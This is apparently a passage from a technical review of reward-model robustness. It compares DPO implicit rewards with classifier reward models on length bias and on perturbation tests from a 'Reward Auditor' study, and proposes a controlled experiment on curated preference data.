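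Length could be one reason for the weak implicit rewards. The answers average 528 tokens at the tersest setting and 1,117 at the most verbose, and a sum over every token can build up large differences unrelated to the request. Zhou and Li also scored answers by their log-probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no reference model, and gave each token 7% less weight than the one before. The weights add up to only about 14 full tokens, so an answer's length hardly affects this score. It reached 61.3%, which fits the length explanation, although the different base model may have helped.

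### Rewriting the answers

A second benchmark study from 2026 includes DPO policies and finds them at opposite extremes. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure how confidently a reward model prefers the better answer, $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, before and after a change to the text. They divide the average loss of confidence by the standard deviation of the loss to get an effect size. To test whether a loss could be due to chance, they repeatedly flip the signs of the individual changes at random and count how often the result is at least as large as the observed one.

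They applied this test to 26 reward models on RM-Bench's answers, with five changes to the prompts, such as typing errors, and five to the answers. The table gives effect sizes for the changes to chat answers. Positive numbers mean a loss of confidence, and an asterisk marks those unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change to the answers | Tülu 2 DPO 13B | SOLAR 10.7B (DPO) | Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
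|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.09 | 0.77* | 0.06 | −0.38 |
| Markdown | 0.08 | 0.91* | 0.23* | −0.49 |
| Synonyms | −0.05 | 0.27* | 0.38* | 0.45* |
| Another language | −0.08 | 0.46* | 0.46* | 0.55* |
| Another language and Markdown | 0.01 | 0.70* | 0.25* | 0.17* |

Tülu 2 DPO had no significant loss under any of the ten changes. Only three other models achieved this, all of them classifiers. SOLAR had the largest losses of all 26 models on length and on Markdown. Two policies cannot represent every DPO model, but these two compute their scores the same way, so their base models and training data are more likely causes of such a wide difference.

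Tülu 2 DPO also kept its confidence when synonyms replaced key words. This conflicts with the finding by Razin and colleagues that implicit rewards handle reworded answers poorly, although SOLAR lost confidence on the same test, which agrees with their finding.

In the two Skywork columns, the newer model became more confident on longer answers and on Markdown, where the older one had lost confidence or stayed about the same. With synonyms and translation, the newer model lost slightly more confidence than the older one. Better data curation therefore seems to have reduced sensitivity to format but not to wording.

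Changing the scale of a reward model's scores changes its confidence but not its accuracy. For an implicit reward, a gap of 10 between two log-ratios gives a confidence above 99.99% if the scorer leaves out $\beta$, and 73% if it multiplies the gap by $\beta = 0.1$. Effect sizes for implicit rewards and classifiers are therefore not on a common scale, which limits comparisons between them.

A small loss also does not show that a model resists style bias. Tülu 2 DPO's Hard accuracy in chat is only 31.9%. Zang and colleagues' definition compares an original pair with a changed pair, so the test mainly measures whether a model can still tell two answers apart after both change, which the Hard tier does not measure.

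The losses seem to matter in training. For each of ten reward models, the researchers trained one policy on clean text and another on text with the same kinds of changes. The greater a reward model's losses in the audit, the worse the policy trained on changed text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

Most of this evidence compares models that differ in data, base model and kind of reward model all at once, so it is hard to tell how much the kind of reward model matters. The V2 results show that better data can raise a classifier's Hard accuracy by more than any difference between kinds of model in the matched comparison. But all eight V2 models are classifiers, so the results don't show what an implicit reward would learn from the same pairs. When Lin and colleagues held the data and the base model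 fixed, the classifier still did better than the implicit reward on unfamiliar data.

The difference between the two kinds of reward model may shrink with more training data. The classifier's advantage on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was much smaller in Lin and colleagues' experiments than in those of Razin and colleagues, who used far fewer training pairs. But the two groups also used different models and settings.

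Curating the training data is also unlikely to remove the length bias that appears when a policy scores its own answers, because the score is a sum over tokens that tends to rise with length whatever labels the policy learned from. A classifier doesn't sum over tokens, so its length bias depends more directly on the preference pairs it was trained on.

Testing an implicit reward on curated data would not require all 26 million pairs, since 290,000 worked well for a classifier. A DPO policy and a classifier could both start from Llama 3.1 8B and train on that smaller set, with equal effort spent on tuning. If both reached a Hard accuracy near 80% while staying accurate on Easy, the result would be mostly due to the data. If only the classifier did, the way the implicit reward computes its score would be the more likely obstacle.
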